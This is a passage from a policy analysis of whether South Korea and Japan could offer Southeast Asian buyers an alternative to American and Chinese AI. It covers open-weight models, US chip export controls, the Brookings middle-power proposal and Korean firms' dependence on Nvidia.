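Fulcrum's *China's Open Source Revolution in Generative AI* points out that open-weight models appeal to Southeast Asian governments because governments can run them at home and keep sensitive data in the country. It also notes that Singapore reportedly spent $52 million on SEA-LION, eight times what the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had spent on its model. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, so the real gap is smaller. Even so, Singapore has since built a version of SEA-LION on Qwen, which suggests that even a rich government sees little point in building a model from scratch.

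South Korea and Japan also face competition for the role of third supplier. Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral offer governments secure installations and support for local languages, according to *미·중 AI 패권 틈새 노린 코히어·미스트랄AI…소버린 AI 경쟁 본격화* (장, 2026). India, potentially the largest customer, is funding 20 model projects of its own, chosen from 506 proposals (김).

The United States competes by offering complete systems. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to export packages combining American chips, models, security and applications. Washington also leads Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) highlights a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August. The draft warns countries that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations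 conflict with our own". The likely target was a Chinese-led AI organisation launched in July with 29 founding members, but the draft doesn't name China, and its wording could also cover a Japanese and Korean project. Reuters could not determine whether Washington would send the letter.

American chip rules may help South Korea and Japan more than their own export programmes do. On 31 May 2026, the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in any country. That closed off new purchases through Singapore and Malaysia, according to Wing, but Chinese labs could still rent Nvidia processors in other companies' data centres. A rule in force since 19 November targets these rentals by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business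 Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

Slower Chinese releases would give South Korea's frontier project more time to catch up. South Korea and Japan's opportunity would then depend on Washington keeping the rule, and Chinese labs could end it by switching to Chinese processors or training more efficiently.

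Stricter controls could also make it harder for Asian buyers to get chips. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million, but such cases give American officials a reason to examine honest buyers more closely.

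### Partners or rivals

A joint offer from South Korea and Japan would have a better chance than two separate ones. The Korea International Trade Association and Japan's Keizai Doyukai, both business associations, issued their joint proposal in January after four rounds of talks over two years. President Lee was visiting Japan at the time, and he and Takaichi agreed to start working-level consultations on AI and intellectual property, according to The Korea Times' *Biz circles of Korea, Japan call for stronger industrial cooperation* (2026).

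By early December, those consultations did not appear to have led to a joint model, shared computing or common purchasing. European companies seem to be moving faster. 김 reported that on 2 December, Mistral agreed with ASML, Airbus, BMW, Siemens and others to cooperate on computing and industrial AI. That is also only an agreement, but it at least names the companies that would build the systems and some that could use them.

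LINE shows both how much the two countries could achieve together and why cooperation is difficult. A Japanese and a Korean company share the product, which most people in Thailand and Taiwan use. But after users' data leaked through Naver's systems, Japan's communications ministry pressed LINE's operator in 2024 to review its ties with Naver, including Naver's shareholding. Many South Koreans saw this as an attempt to push a Korean company out. A shared foundation model would raise the same questions about who holds the data and who controls the company.

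South Korea and Japan have both set ambitious targets in physical AI, where they are competing for much of the same business. Both also hope to train robots on what experienced workers know. At an October discussion described in *Korea's blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the former presidential adviser Lim Jong-in proposed turning shipyard welders' skills into training data.

At the same discussion, lawmaker Lee Jun-seok doubted that humanoids were the best choice for factories. He said toilet-cleaning robots had drawn the most buyers at a Chinese exhibition, although dancing humanoids had drawn the crowds. He is probably right about the demand, but specialised machines such as welding robots would put South Korea in more direct competition with Fanuc and Yaskawa.

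### The case for middle powers

Brookings makes the most developed case that countries other than the US and China can keep a real choice in AI. It accepts that none of them can build every layer of AI, and that cheap Chinese open-weight models give them less reason to fund another general chatbot. It thinks they have a better chance with AI for factories and infrastructure, where American platforms are less established.

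China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. Brookings therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea against competing on price. It wants them to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where a buyer may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is.

Governments would create the market by committing to buy. Public authorities in the European Union spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, services and construction. If some of that went to the coalition's products under binding contracts, companies could borrow against the expected income, much as Airbus relied on early orders from airlines. The first project could grow out of Noetra, the company building Japan's model for robots. South Korean suppliers would be able to bid for European and Japanese contracts,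 and European and Japanese suppliers for Korean ones.

This is a good plan for creating demand, and it fits what Japan and South Korea do well. Its weaknesses are time and organisation. Noetra expects to have its model for robots around fiscal 2030. Brookings estimates that a serious effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national programmes could provide tens of billions. South Korea and Japan already plan about $1.2 trillion of investment in AI and data centres, but most of that money belongs to companies with their own projects.

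The plan also has little to offer Thailand for now. Brookings names Canada, India, Britain, Australia and the Nordic countries as possible later members, but no country in Southeast Asia. Rich countries would mainly be protecting their own choices. A Thai port or power company could buy the systems once they had worked well elsewhere, but Chinese systems would probably still be cheaper.

### How American the alternative would be

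One objection is that South Korea and Japan would be selling American AI with local service, rather than an alternative to it. Nvidia makes the processors, has helped to design the Korean data centres and plans to buy about 4.5% of Naver, which could make it the third-largest shareholder (Fan, 2026, in *Nvidia invests US$1B in Naver's sovereign AI push*). Noetra's processors will also come from Nvidia.

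Bae Sung-joon, an executive at Naver Cloud, answered much of this at a forum in Seoul in October. iNews24 reported that he admitted South Korea depends on Nvidia and said practically no country can supply every layer itself. He thinks the important question is who decides where the data is kept, which security rules apply and how the service changes. He also thinks experience running a cloud service is harder to acquire quickly than chips or models.

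The US order of June 2026 supports his point. According to Brookings, Anthropic's customers had to wait until the US government lifted the controls. A Thai ministry running a Korean model on its own machines would not have lost service, even if those machines used Nvidia processors.

But Naver's rental business fits poorly with Bae's definition. If the ministry rented its AI from Sejong, a Korean company would make many of those decisions, and both South Korean law and American export rules would apply. Naver has also struggled to win this argument in South Korea, where foreign companies held 62.1% of the market for rented computing infrastructure in 2021, according to figures Bae presented.

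The Korean web portal Daum has gone further than any of the exports towards an alternative to US and Chinese AI. *다음 AI 요약, 퓨리오사AI NPU로 돌린다* (정, 2026) reports that since July, Daum has run its AI search summaries on Upstage's model and on processors from the Korean start-up FuriosaAI. TSMC makes those processors in Taiwan using American technology, so Washington could still interfere with the supply. They also only run a finished model, which is easier than training one. Still, a Thai buyer could in principle order the same combination and do without Nvidia for everyday use.

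Handelsblatt's fifth claim is therefore right about what Japan and some Korean companies want, but only partly right about what they can supply. They can supply models in neglected languages, software that governments run themselves and perhaps, in a few years, robots and control systems for buyers who refuse Chinese ones. The claim fails for large-scale computing, because the US government can still decide whether South Korea and Japan get the next generation of processors.
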